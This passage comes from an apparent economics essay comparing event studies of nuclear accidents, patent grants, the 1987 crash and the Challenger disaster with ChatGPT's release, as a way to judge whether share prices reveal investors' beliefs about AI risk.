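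The nuclear studies are mixed on this point. Aktar and Chen and colleagues found no significant change in utilities' betas after Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. But the Japanese share-price study found that betas rose after Fukushima, and Lopatta found the same for nuclear companies in countries whose governments turned most strongly against nuclear power. Investors can diversify away an accident at one nuclear plant more easily than a policy that affects every plant at once.

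### Valuing thousands of patents

Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Noah Stoffman (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, use US firms' stock returns over the three days starting with the announcement of each patent grant, for patents going back to 1926, rather than relying on a single date. Most of the movement in those returns is unrelated to the patent, so they estimate how much more volatile returns are when firms receive patents than at other times, and attribute only the extra part to the patents.

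They also correct for what investors already expected. An application had about a 56% chance of success, so the share price should already include 56% of the patent's value before the grant. The grant adds the remaining 44%. If that raises the firm's value by $1 million, the patent is worth $1 million ÷ 0.44, or about $2.3 million.

Later events support their estimates. Patents with higher estimated values received more citations, and the firms that owned them grew faster while their competitors shrank. But the method assumes that a patent is never worth less than zero. This is reasonable for patents because owners can ignore them, but an AI release may harm a firm even if the firm doesn't use the product. Researchers who applied the method to AI would have to drop the assumption, and would lose much of their ability to separate the release's effect on stock prices from the effects of other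 news.

### The crash of 1987

The best evidence that one event can permanently change the price of tail risk comes from the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 fell by about 20%. Before the crash, options on the index with different strikes had fairly similar implied volatilities. Since then, deep out-of-the-money puts have been much more expensive than other options by this measure.

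Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein (1996) calculated from these prices that, after the crash, the risk-neutral probability of a fall of about 36% in a year was roughly ten times as high as under the bell-shaped distribution of returns that the standard option formula assumes. Luca Benzoni, Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Robert Goldstein (2011) attribute the change to learning. In their model, a rare crash makes investors raise their estimate of how often crashes happen. This lowers share prices immediately and raises the price of protection for a long time, even though the real economy barely changes.

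A burst of attention should have faded within a few years, so the persistence suggests a lasting change in belief. But option prices reflect both how likely investors think a crash is and how much they dread one, and the dealers who sell puts may also have become more cautious after their losses. ChatGPT's release gave investors much less reason to revise their beliefs permanently, because it was at most a hint that a disaster was possible, while the crash was a disaster they had lived through.

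### How an AI launch compares

The table compares the earlier cases with the release of ChatGPT on five features that affect how much a researcher can learn from prices.

| Case | Surprise | Outcome known later | Clear exposure | Speed of learning | Losses investors can trade or insure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb fuel, 1954 | Partial | Yes | Yes | Weeks | Yes |
| Challenger, 1986 | Complete | Yes | Yes | Hours | Yes |
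| Nuclear accidents | Complete | Partly | Mostly | Days to weeks | Up to the liability limit |
| Computing, 1970s | Unclear | Yes | Only in hindsight | Years | Partly |
| Patent grants | Partial | Yes | Yes | Days | Yes |
| Crash of 1987 | Nearly complete | Partly | Yes | Hours | Yes |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Large | Not for the worst outcomes | Estimated | Weeks or longer | Only for harm to firms |

ChatGPT's release largely surprised investors, but most later AI launches did not. The patent study suggests correcting for this by scaling up the price change according to how likely investors thought the event was. Prediction markets can supply that probability for a release date, but rarely for how capable or dangerous the model will be.

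The largest difference is whether the outcome can be checked. We know that Alchian was right about lithium and that investors were right about Morton Thiokol because the facts later came out. Ceccarelli and Wang can partly check their result against later data breaches, but a few years without a catastrophe can't show whether a revised estimate of a 1% chance of catastrophe was right. If the chance were 1% a year, a decade without a catastrophe would still be about 90% likely.

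Firms' exposure to AI is also less certain than their exposure to these earlier technologies. Lithium Corporation sold mainly lithium, and public records list each utility's reactors. Researchers have to infer exposure to AI from job descriptions, employees' profiles and earnings calls, and errors in these measures usually make the difference between exposed and unexposed firms look smaller than it is.

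How quickly investors learn depends on what they have to work out. After the Challenger disaster, they had to work out which of four companies was responsible, and they may have had help from people who knew about the seals. No insider knew, when ChatGPT was released, which retailers or banks would suffer an AI accident years later. If investors learn about AI as slowly as they seem to have learned about computing, a two-week window will capture only a small part of the change in their beliefs.

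Insurance can keep a danger from showing up in share prices. If a firm's insurer would pay for a data breach, the firm's shares may hardly fall when breaches become more likely. The price of the firm's next insurance policy would be better evidence of the danger. A liability cap for AI developers, like the one for nuclear power, would have a similar effect on share prices.
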